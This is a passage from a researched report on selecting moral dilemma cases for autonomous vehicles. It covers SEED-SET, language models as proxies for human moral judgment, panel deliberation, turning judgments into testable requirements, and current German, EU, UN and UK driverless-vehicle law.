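The Bayesian method worked well even when people occasionally answered by mistake. It also recovered when people's values changed partway through, if each case had only five features. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they relied on outdated answers. They also lost most of their advantage over random questions when people's values fluctuated from one question to the next, or when people followed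 if-then rules but the software assumed a weighted sum. Real people's moral answers can also be unstable, so the method suits long surveys with few features better than a panel that meets to reconsider its views.

### Expected disagreement

If a share p of people would choose one of two actions, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p), the measure used in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025). It is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 if nine in ten people agree. Choosing the situations with the highest variance probably fits deliberation best, because designers can't assume that people who are divided would accept either answer. But designers have to forecast people's answers before asking them.

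One inexpensive way to predict whether people will disagree about a situation is to check whether language models disagree about it. Another is to measure how much one model's answer changes when testers reword the question. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), most models' answers varied more on texts that human coders disagreed about, although Mistral's varied less. The tasks involved labelling texts, so the result may not apply to moral dilemmas. People also disagreed more about longer texts, which suggests that testers should keep their descriptions to a similar length.

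Even a perfect forecast would miss some important cases. If a car passes wheelchair users too closely and only they object, p(1 − p) is close to zero.

No single rule is good enough to fill all 60 places. A reasonable split might give 20 places to the cases with the most risk, 15 to types of cases that are still missing, 15 to cases where people are predicted to disagree, and 10 to cases drawn at random, which can reveal what the other rules overlook.

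### How SEED-SET chooses scenarios

MIT's SEED-SET automates part of this choice. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, use two statistical models in sequence:

scenario x → measurable outcomes y → stakeholder's preference z

Both models, g for outcomes and h for preference scores, are Gaussian processes, which predict a value for any input and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. Splitting the problem between two models makes it easier to learn. For example, a scenario in the larger power-grid test has 40 settings, but the stakeholder's preference depends on only four outcomes.

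Few people could give a plan a meaningful fairness score of 7.3, so stakeholders only say which of two outcomes they prefer. SEED-SET assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ((h(y₁) − h(y₂)) / (√2 λ))

where λ measures how noisy the answers are and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. Two equally good outcomes each have a 50% chance of winning. If the difference in h equals √2 λ, the better one wins 84% of the time.

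To choose the next scenarios, SEED-SET looks for high values of

V(x) = I(g; y) + E[I(h; z) + h(y)]

This slightly simplified formula adds up three terms:

- I(g; y) is how much a simulation would reveal about the link between scenarios and outcomes
- I(h; z) is how much a comparison would reveal about the stakeholder's preferences
- h(y) is how much the stakeholder should like the outcomes

The first two are expected information. The third directs the search towards scenarios the stakeholder prefers. In each round, SEED-SET picks two scenarios, simulates both, gets a judgment on which outcome is better, and updates its models.

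### Tests on a power grid, a fire and city traffic

Parashar and colleagues tested SEED-SET on three problems, with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in place of human stakeholders.

| Test | What the scenario sets | Outcomes | What GPT-4o's instructions favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Where to install local energy equipment, and its limits | Evenness of voltage, cost, service to neglected areas, resilience | Service to neglected areas, then low cost |
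| Fire rescue by drone | Positions of buildings, density of trees | Damage from fire retardant, damage from fire, risk of spread | High retardant damage and high risk of spread |
| Traffic routing | Start and destination | Length of route, and a cost that rises near pedestrians and schools | Long, costly routes |

The baselines included random selection and a single Gaussian process that predicted preferences directly from the scenario. In the grid and fire tests, the baselines also included two versions of the simpler method for picking questions that Keswani and colleagues had tested. On the smaller of two power grids, the researchers added four versions of BOPE, a method that separates learning preferences from choosing experiments.

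SEED-SET found up to twice as many "optimal" test cases as the baselines and covered the space of possible scenarios 1.25 times as well. According to the project's web page, *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, optimal cases are those in the top tenth by preference score. For the power grid, that score was the figure for neglected areas minus half the cost, a formula the researchers wrote to imitate GPT-4o's instructions. The single Gaussian process did fairly well on the small grid but failed on the large one, which supports splitting the problem in two.

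Some of the comparisons give SEED-SET an advantage because, as Parashar and colleagues acknowledge, the question-picking methods are meant to predict preferences accurately, not to generate preferred scenarios. In the fire test, a version of SEED-SET that used only the third term of the score beat a version that used only the first two. Using all three terms improved the results further, but by a smaller amount. Much of the success therefore came from moving towards scenarios the judge liked.

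GPT-4o's task in the power grid test was also simple enough for a few lines of code. It was instructed to pick the plan with the higher figure for neglected areas, or the cheaper plan if those figures differed by 0.5 or less. In the fire test, changing the model, its randomness setting or the wording of the prompt barely affected the results, but this shows only that the models can follow a stated criterion.

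In a harder test, GPT-4o had to find a fair compromise between four groups, including policymakers and a community advocate. When the researchers removed cost from the utility operator's list of concerns, the search moved to more expensive plans. SEED-SET evidently responds to what stakeholders want, but whoever writes the prompt can change which cases people see by deleting one word.

The only human data came from a survey of travel between Sydney and Melbourne. GPT-4o received details of 12 travellers, then judged which of two profiles was more likely to prefer flying. The profiles it picked had average travel times close to those of real air travellers (115 compared with 125) but nearly double the average waiting time (87 compared with 47). The researchers attribute the difference to their simulator. Guessing who would fly is also not a moral judgment. The planned user study doesn't seem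 to have appeared since MIT News described the work in April 2026.

### What SEED-SET takes for granted

SEED-SET assumes that the system under test and the range of scenarios stay fixed. A software update would make the first model out of date, but because the two models are separate, testers could keep the second, since people's views about outcomes don't depend on the software version.

It also assumes that testers know every relevant outcome in advance, which is a more serious limitation. Suppose two power plans have the same four scores, but one cuts off somebody who depends on a ventilator at home. The second model receives identical inputs for both plans, so no number of comparisons would reveal the difference. Testers could let judges answer "I need to know something else" and add the information they ask for.

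Finally, SEED-SET assumes that stakeholders answer truthfully and that their underlying preferences don't change. It allows for random noise in the answers, but simulations by Keswani and colleagues show how a real change of mind can mislead this kind of search. A company that takes part as a stakeholder may also not answer truthfully if it doesn't want people to examine its hardest cases.

### Changing SEED-SET to find no-win situations

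SEED-SET as published doesn't search for no-win situations. In the power-grid test, it looks for plans that the stakeholder likes. In the other two tests, it looks for harmful scenarios, but a better action may have been available in each of them. For example, the harm may have occurred because the drone sprayed the wrong building.

The first model would have to predict outcomes from the action as well as the scenario. In the power-grid test, the "scenario" is really the plan itself, so testers would have to vary things the system can't control, such as demand or storm damage. They could then replace the third term of the score with

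−max_a E[h(g(x, a))]

which is highest when the stakeholder dislikes even the best action. The first model could predict the results of most actions, so testers would need to simulate only the promising ones.

Comparing the available actions only with each other can't show whether the best one is acceptable, because even the best outcome may be terrible. Testers would need a reference outcome that people consider barely acceptable. A scenario would count as no-win if people preferred the reference to the outcome of every available action.

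Testers could also find dilemmas by training a separate preference model for each group of stakeholders and looking for scenarios in which the groups favour different actions. Suppose a fire is burning between a food court and a gas station. Spraying it would contaminate the food court, while waiting might let the fire reach the gas station. If residents favour spraying and the food sellers favour waiting, people should judge the case. Asking GPT-4o for one compromise would hide the disagreement.

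### How well language models stand in for people

There is some evidence that proxy judges can imitate people fairly well. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) cites a project that used language models to replicate about 75% of 156 psychology and management experiments. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues tested three leading models from late 2025 on 500 moral questions. The models matched the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of the questions, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

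Machidon and colleagues stress that the models gave different reasons from people. On everyday moral questions, they measured overlap as the number of reasons two judges shared, divided by the number that either gave. Overlap averaged 0.35 between a person and a model, 0.42 between two people, and 0.69 between leading models. So a model's reasons were not much further from a person's than another person's were. The 0.69 is more worrying for a search, because it suggests that more models would add few new reasons.

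Small changes in a scenario can also expose a poor proxy. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of that study's scenarios and changed a few words in each. When somebody cut off an elder's beard "to shame him", people gave an average rating of −2.9 (negative numbers mean wrong). When the purpose was "to shave him", their average rose to 0.5. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, rated the two versions −3.9 and −3.8. Newer models may well rate such pairs differently, but testers should check, because a search works by making small changes like these.

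Other changes affect models' answers when they shouldn't. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) reports that wording, option order and the assigned persona can all influence simulated answers. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that placing morally irrelevant text before a question shifted models' choices. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that inducing an emotion reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no moral judgments, though more capable models were less susceptible.

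But greater ability doesn't remove every difference between models and people. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 19 model configurations a case that researchers had already put to people. Two patients need the same kidney, and patient B's drinking, smoking or drug use may have contributed to the illness. Models and people rated patients like B almost equally responsible for their behaviour, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. Yet 68% of people gave the kidney to patient A, while most models chose at random. Models with extended reasoning chose patient A 9% of the time, compared with 25% for those without it.

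The models' choices may be morally better, since ethicists don't agree that past behaviour should count. But using them as a proxy for people's choices would give a false picture of public opinion. People's choices for or against patient A score 0.22 on the formula for disagreement, close to the maximum of 0.25. The reasoning models' choices score 0.09, so a filter based on them could discard the case as nearly settled.

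Models seem to underestimate disagreement more generally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, reports that larger models' choices follow the overall preferences in the Moral Machine data but are exaggerated, almost all-or-nothing. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgments with 51,776 human judgments on 1,618 personal dilemmas from Reddit. The models' answers were close to people's when people agreed. When people split almost evenly, the share of GPT models' answers that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. An even split among people might therefore appear as 84 to 16 in a model's answers, which would lower the disagreement score from 0.25 to 0.13.

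Russo and colleagues reduced the mismatch by 64% by prompting models with values that people had mentioned in similar dilemmas. This method is promising, but testers would first need to collect people's reasons for each kind of dilemma.

### Keeping the choice with people

A proxy judge is useful for quickly sorting cases before people look at them. It can remove duplicates, flag descriptions with missing facts and apply a criterion that people have written down. Mistakes in these tasks are fairly easy to spot.

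Letting a model decide which moral questions are worth asking is circular. If the model wrongly treats a question as settled, people never see the case and so can't correct the model. Their answers to the remaining cases could then make the model look reliable. Giving the model a persona doesn't solve this, because, as *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) points out, a model prompted to act as a certain person still lacks that person's body and experience.

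Schröder and colleagues recommend checking models against human answers for every new use. They also cite the objection that researchers who need people for this check might as well use them for the whole study. The objection is strong for a survey of 200 people but weaker for triage, where people could check a few hundred cases and leave thousands to the model.

The check has to include cases that the proxy rejected. Suppose a search returns 5,000 cases and the proxy rejects 4,700. At three minutes each, people could read a random sample of 100 rejected cases in about five hours. If they found even one worth discussing, testers should loosen the filter and look for similar cases. If they found none, up to 3% of the rejected cases, or about 140, could still be worth discussing by the earlier 3/n rule, which is more than twice as many as the panel could judge in its week.

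## Collecting judgments and turning them into requirements

A search program stores each no-win situation as a list of positions, speeds and risks. Before a panel can spend its week judging 60 of them, somebody has to describe them so that people without an engineering degree can follow. Afterwards, somebody has to turn the panel's answers into requirements that engineers can implement and test.

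### Describing a case

In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The panel could see the two remaining options side by side, with the risks converted into deaths per 1,000 such events. The risks and the ranges in brackets are invented.

| Deaths per 1,000 events | Brake in lane | Brake and swerve right into a parked truck |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 40 (20 to 60) | 10 (5 to 20) |
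| Passengers | 0 | 20 (10 to 40) |
| Total | 40 (20 to 60) | 30 (15 to 60) |

The ranges show that braking could be safer overall. Without them, swerving would seem to save ten lives in every 1,000 events. It is much clearer that swerving moves risk from the pedestrian to the passenger.

In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander recommend describing a risk by its size, who is exposed to it, where and when the harm would occur, and what would cause it. For example, a car that causes a traffic jam may hurt nobody nearby but delay an ambulance several streets away. They also argue that people can't give informed consent to a risk they don't know about. If a developer puts passengers' safety before pedestrians', it should tell both groups.

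The description should include any earlier action that would have prevented the situation, along with its drawbacks. For example, at 40 km/h the car would have stopped just short of the pedestrian, but the lower speed adds 18 seconds to every kilometre. The description should also list the options the testers ruled out, such as swerving left into the oncoming car, in case the panel disagrees with their reasons.

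Testers should have each panel member both read and watch each case, because the ethicists in the study by Cecchini and colleagues gave opposite ratings depending on the format. If a member's two answers differ, the panel should discuss why before anyone uses them.

### Surveys, simulators and panels

Online surveys are cheap and reach far more people than a panel, but respondents can't ask about a missing fact. Simple comparisons, such as the ones SEED-SET uses, show which option somebody prefers but not why.

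Behzadan, Minton and Munir (2018), in *TrolleyMod v1.0*, object that the scenes in most experiments are too simple and may leave out morally important details. They built TrolleyMod, free software that lets people drive in a realistic simulator. The car accelerates by itself, the driver can only swerve left or right, and experimenters can add invisible barriers so the car has to hit something. The streets look more real than a cartoon in a survey, but the choice is just as artificial because a real driver could usually brake.

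In *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?*, Pradhan, Jeong and Ross (2019) compared what people did in a simulated crash with what they later thought was right. Sixteen people each drove an ordinary route for 10 to 15 minutes. At the end, a truck pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus into the driver's lane. The driver was travelling at about 30 mph, and the researchers had programmed the brakes to fail. The driver could hit the truck head-on, swerve right into barriers or swerve left into the school bus. Afterwards, the drivers watched a video of the scene and named the response they thought was most ethical.

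| | Avoided the bus | Hit the bus |
|---|---|---|
| What the drivers did | 7 | 9 |
| What they later called most ethical | 11 | 5 |

Only half of the drivers had done what they later recommended. Of the other eight, six had steered into the bus but later chose an option that avoided it, and two had done the reverse. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance in about 29% of such experiments, so the study doesn't establish that drivers tend to act against their own judgment.

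The simulator study suggests that simulators are a poor way to collect normative judgments. None of the drivers described the crash as an ethical choice, and the researchers aren't sure that the drivers noticed the school bus. Although the brakes had failed, fourteen drivers pressed the brake pedal, and seven later included braking in the most ethical response. Of the six who wished they had reacted differently, most wished they had driven more slowly or paid more attention. A simulator can help panel members understand how quickly a scene develops, but a driver's reflex is a weak guide to what a car should do, because the car's designers have months to decide.

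A panel suits the task better because its members can question engineers, hear from people who would bear the risk, and explain their answers. But confident members can sway the rest, and whoever selects the members can influence the result. Menon and Alexander cite a Singaporean study in which people likely to benefit from automated cars, such as high-income city dwellers, were more willing to accept the risks. A panel made up mostly of such people might set the risk threshold too high.

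A reasonable procedure is for panel members to answer privately, discuss the case, and then answer privately again and give their reasons. A short survey can then check whether the wider public would find the panel's answers surprising.

### How often people change their answers

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people give the same answer to the same moral question on different days. Participants decided which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

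The larger of two studies analysed answers from 52 people. They departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on three easy pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

On the controversial pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice (for one pair, 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1), so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. Changes were more common when the two patients were nearly equal by the person's own priorities, which the researchers estimated from all of that person's answers.

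Boerstler and colleagues also trained a statistical model on each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. For an imaginary person who always applied the same rules, agreement was only 89%, because each model learned from few answers. Some of the apparent change in people's judgments therefore comes from the method.

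In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions each. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved many competing considerations. Some people relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. An AI system that learns from people should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow considered ones, but the choices alone don't show which kind of change occurred.

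These changes distort a group's result less than an individual's. Suppose 60% of people usually favour braking, and everybody departs from their usual answer 14% of the time. The expected share in favour of braking is

0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.14 ≈ 0.57

which still gives a majority. For one person, asking three times and taking the most common answer would cut the error from 14% to about 5%, if the changes are random and unrelated. It wouldn't help somebody who is evenly torn.

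Testers should therefore repeat a few cases on a later day and ask anyone who changed their answer to explain why. If a new argument persuaded them, testers should use the later answer. If they can't give a reason, testers should treat the case as a close call for that person. The exact rates may differ for traffic cases, since participants in both studies answered questions about kidneys and couldn't discuss their answers.

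### What a panel can decide

A panel doesn't have to choose whom the car endangers. Its discussion can lead to several kinds of result:

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Settled rule | Don't drive onto an occupied pavement to protect the car's passengers |
| Priority order between rules | Avoiding a pedestrian comes before staying in the lane |
| Change that avoids the situation | Drive at no more than 40 km/h past parked vehicles that hide the pavement |
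| Limit on where the system may operate | Stay off narrow streets beside a school when classes end |
| Recorded disagreement | Members disagree about how much risk a passenger should take to protect a pedestrian |

Germany's ordinance on driverless vehicles, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), already limits operation by covering their use only in defined operating areas. Such a limit deprives some people of the service, and they may end up in cars with worse human drivers. For the nurse's question about overdoses, the equivalent would be to give detailed answers only in services that check users' credentials. That would prevent some harm but exclude nurses whose employers don't subscribe.

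*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that documents governing how language models behave should record disagreement by marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. "Underdetermined" means the document's writers have deliberately left the matter open, for example because different countries' laws conflict.

A contested provision has a main version and at least one minority version, with a note of who supports each and why. The same group drafts all the versions, so that the minority versions aren't badly written. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement about it persists after informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and divides social groups rather than individuals. The last condition seems too strict, because a panel can be evenly split even when its members don't divide along social lines.

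Keeping the minority version gives the next panel a starting point and shows whether the same group keeps losing. Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in a computer simulation. The process held up when half of the citizens had bad intentions, as long as people with good intentions held 75% of the seats in the deciding body. The simulation provides evidence about resistance to sabotage but doesn't show whether real people would accept the results.

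A language model can answer a contested question by explaining the different views or referring it to a person, but a car about to hit a bus can do neither. Even a contested rule for cars therefore needs a default, which developers should publish with the minority's objection.

### Turning a judgment into a test

Engineers can make a priority order testable by building it into the motion planner, the software that chooses the car's path. For each possible path, the planner calculates how badly the car would break each rule. It keeps the paths that break the most important rule least, uses the next rule to choose among those, and continues down the list.

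| Path | Total risk to people outside the car | Risk to the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 4% | 0% |
| Brake and swerve left | 4% | 3% |
| Brake and swerve right | 1% | 2% |

The planner must swerve right if the panel ranks people outside the car above the passenger, and brake in its lane if the panel ranks the passenger first. Testers can run the scene and check that the car does this.

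A strict order that puts people outside the car first would make the planner expose the passenger to a 30% risk of death to reduce a pedestrian's risk from 1.01% to 1.00%. Engineers can prevent this by retaining every path whose risk to pedestrians is within, say, half a percentage point of the lowest, and then applying the next rule to those paths. The panel should help to set this margin, because the margin determines when a benefit to the pedestrian is too small to justify endangering the passenger.

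Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, test cars without specifying the right action for every scene. They use metamorphic testing, in which testers change part of a scene and check whether the car's behaviour changes as it should. They propose four relations:

- if only a person's age, gender, skin tone or height changes, the car drives exactly as before
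- the car is less likely to hit a person than a pet
- if one of two lanes contains fewer people, and they are otherwise like those in the other lane, the car causes no more casualties than the number in the emptier lane
- the car is more likely to hit people who are breaking traffic rules than people who are obeying them

The researchers tried this on the driving software built into a commercial simulator, starting the car at speeds such as 100 km/h so that it couldn't stop in time. In one scene, with a woman ahead and a girl in the left lane, the car tended to hit the girl instead of the woman. In another, it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar.

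The scene with the girl isn't enough to show bias against children, because the car may just tend to swerve left. Testers could find out by swapping the woman and the girl. The relation about traffic rules is also less widely acceptable than Tang and colleagues suggest. It doesn't account for how many people would be hit, so it would favour hitting five jaywalkers over one person crossing legally.

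A panel could supply better relations by explaining its answers. Suppose it prefers that the car swerve right when the passenger's risk is 2%, but brake when that risk is 6%. If nothing else changes, the car should also swerve at 1%, and it should switch to braking somewhere between 2% and 6%. Testers can check whether it does in thousands of scenes the panel has never seen.

Menon and Alexander connect such tests to the moral principle behind them by adapting the safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim about a system. Developers turn an ethical principle into a risk profile, which states how they trade one risk against another. They then derive design requirements from the profile and test the car against those requirements.

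Two of these profiles are equal improvement, which reduces every risk by the same amount, and equal outcomes, which brings every risk to the same level. Suppose the pedestrian's risk is 4% and the passenger's is 2%, and engineers can remove two percentage points in total. Equal improvement would leave the risks at 3% and 1%, while equal outcomes would leave both at 2%. The total risk is the same in both cases, so engineers can't use a safety target based on the total to choose between them.

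If a car fails a test, developers return to the requirements. If it behaves unexpectedly after deployment and breaks an ethical requirement, they go back further and reconsider what people expect of a car in that setting. The procedure is sensible, but Menon and Alexander left a full case study for later work, so it is hard to tell how much effort the procedure would take for a real car.

### Searching again after a change

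Like any other update, a new rule can create new dilemmas. Suppose the panel chooses the 40 km/h limit past parked vehicles. Impatient drivers behind the car may overtake it, and a new search might find a scene in which one of them meets oncoming traffic and cuts back in. The car then has to brake hard with another vehicle close behind or steer towards the parked vehicles. Similarly, if a rule let a language model give detailed information about overdoses to anyone who claims to be a nurse, other people would soon pretend to be nurses.

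Testers should begin with the quickest checks. They can run the new list of rules through a program such as N-Check, then replay the no-win situations they have already found. They should also run a fresh search with the same computing budget and send any new type of dilemma to the panel.

This process might never end, because a change that protects one person can endanger somebody else. Testers and the panel should agree beforehand on how many rounds to run and how much remaining risk is acceptable. If testers still find serious conflicts in the last round, the developers should restrict where the system operates or postpone deployment.

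### What the law already settles

The law already settles some questions that a panel might otherwise discuss. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If harm to one person or another is unavoidable, the system may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. A panel for a German deployment therefore does not need to debate whether a car should hit a child or an older person.

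The 2022 ordinance added that when a car can protect its passengers only by endangering other people, it may not treat those people's protection as less important than the passengers'. A planner that always put its passengers first would break this rule, but the rule doesn't require a planner to put other people first.

The act and the ordinance don't specify whether the number of victims should count. Germany's 2017 ethics commission had trouble with the same question. It accepted that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but it rejected sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk. The pedestrian example is also unresolved, because German law protects both the pedestrian and the passenger but doesn't set out how to compare a 4% risk with a 2% one.

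The first global rules for driverless cars were not yet in force in early December 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN vehicle standards forum adopted them on 24 June. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gave the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the draft regulation, numbered 185, will become binding at the end of January 2027 for parties that haven't opted out.

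Manufacturers will have to present a safety case, which would be a natural place to document how they handle dilemmas. The rules also cover monitoring after deployment, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. The requirement to drive at least as well as a competent human gives little guidance on whom to endanger, since licensed drivers react differently. Of the sixteen in the simulator, nine steered left, three steered right and four went straight on.

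Rules about fault don't fill this gap. SAE, an engineering organisation, submitted the proposal *ADS* (2026) while the UN rules were in preparation. It would require manufacturers to explain the cause of each collision during approval testing and, if the automated system contributed, to show how they had dealt with the problem. If a bus swerved into the car's lane, the manufacturer could blame the bus driver without ever discussing whom its own car had endangered.

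The European Union's 2026 amendment to its approval rules for fully automated vehicles distinguishes immediate actions to avoid a crash, which it calls operational, from tactical decisions such as choosing a speed or when to overtake. This distinction is useful when writing requirements after a panel. Telling the car to swerve is operational and the 40 km/h limit is tactical, so engineers may need to change different parts of the software.

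Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles. The government must write them with the aim of making automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making British roads safer overall. Both aims concern the amount of risk rather than who bears it.

Menon and Alexander describe a further duty in Britain to reduce a system's overall risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Several designs can meet that standard but distribute the risk differently. For example, more sensitive detection makes a car less likely to miss a pedestrian but more likely to brake for something that isn't there, which could endanger people in the vehicle behind. Either design would be legal, so somebody still has to choose between them.

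### Whether 60 judgments are enough

A fleet can meet far more situations than a panel can judge, so a rule that fits 60 cases may give bad results in others. The simulations by Keswani and colleagues showed that wrong assumptions about how people reason can make this worse.

Testers can measure part of the problem by holding some cases back. They could write the rules from 45 of the panel's judgments, then check whether the rules give the panel's answer in the other 15. If the rules match the panel in 12 of those 15, the success rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 52% to 96%. A perfect score isn't realistic, because people don't always give the same answer when they judge the same case again.

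The mismatches are useful too. The panel may have noticed something the rule leaves out, such as a person standing behind the parked truck, or its members may decide, once they see the rule, that their original answer was inconsistent with their other answers. Philosophers often revise principles and judgments in light of each other, and a panel could do the same if time is set aside for it.

This test covers only cases similar to those the panel judged. A rule about swerving into an empty truck on a 50 km/h street shouldn't apply automatically to a truck with somebody asleep in the cab, or to a motorway. Each rule should therefore state when it applies, and the car needs a default for everything else, perhaps braking in its lane. Developers can record how often their cars use that default in a dilemma. If the cars use it regularly in one type of situation, the panel should judge some cases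 of that type next.
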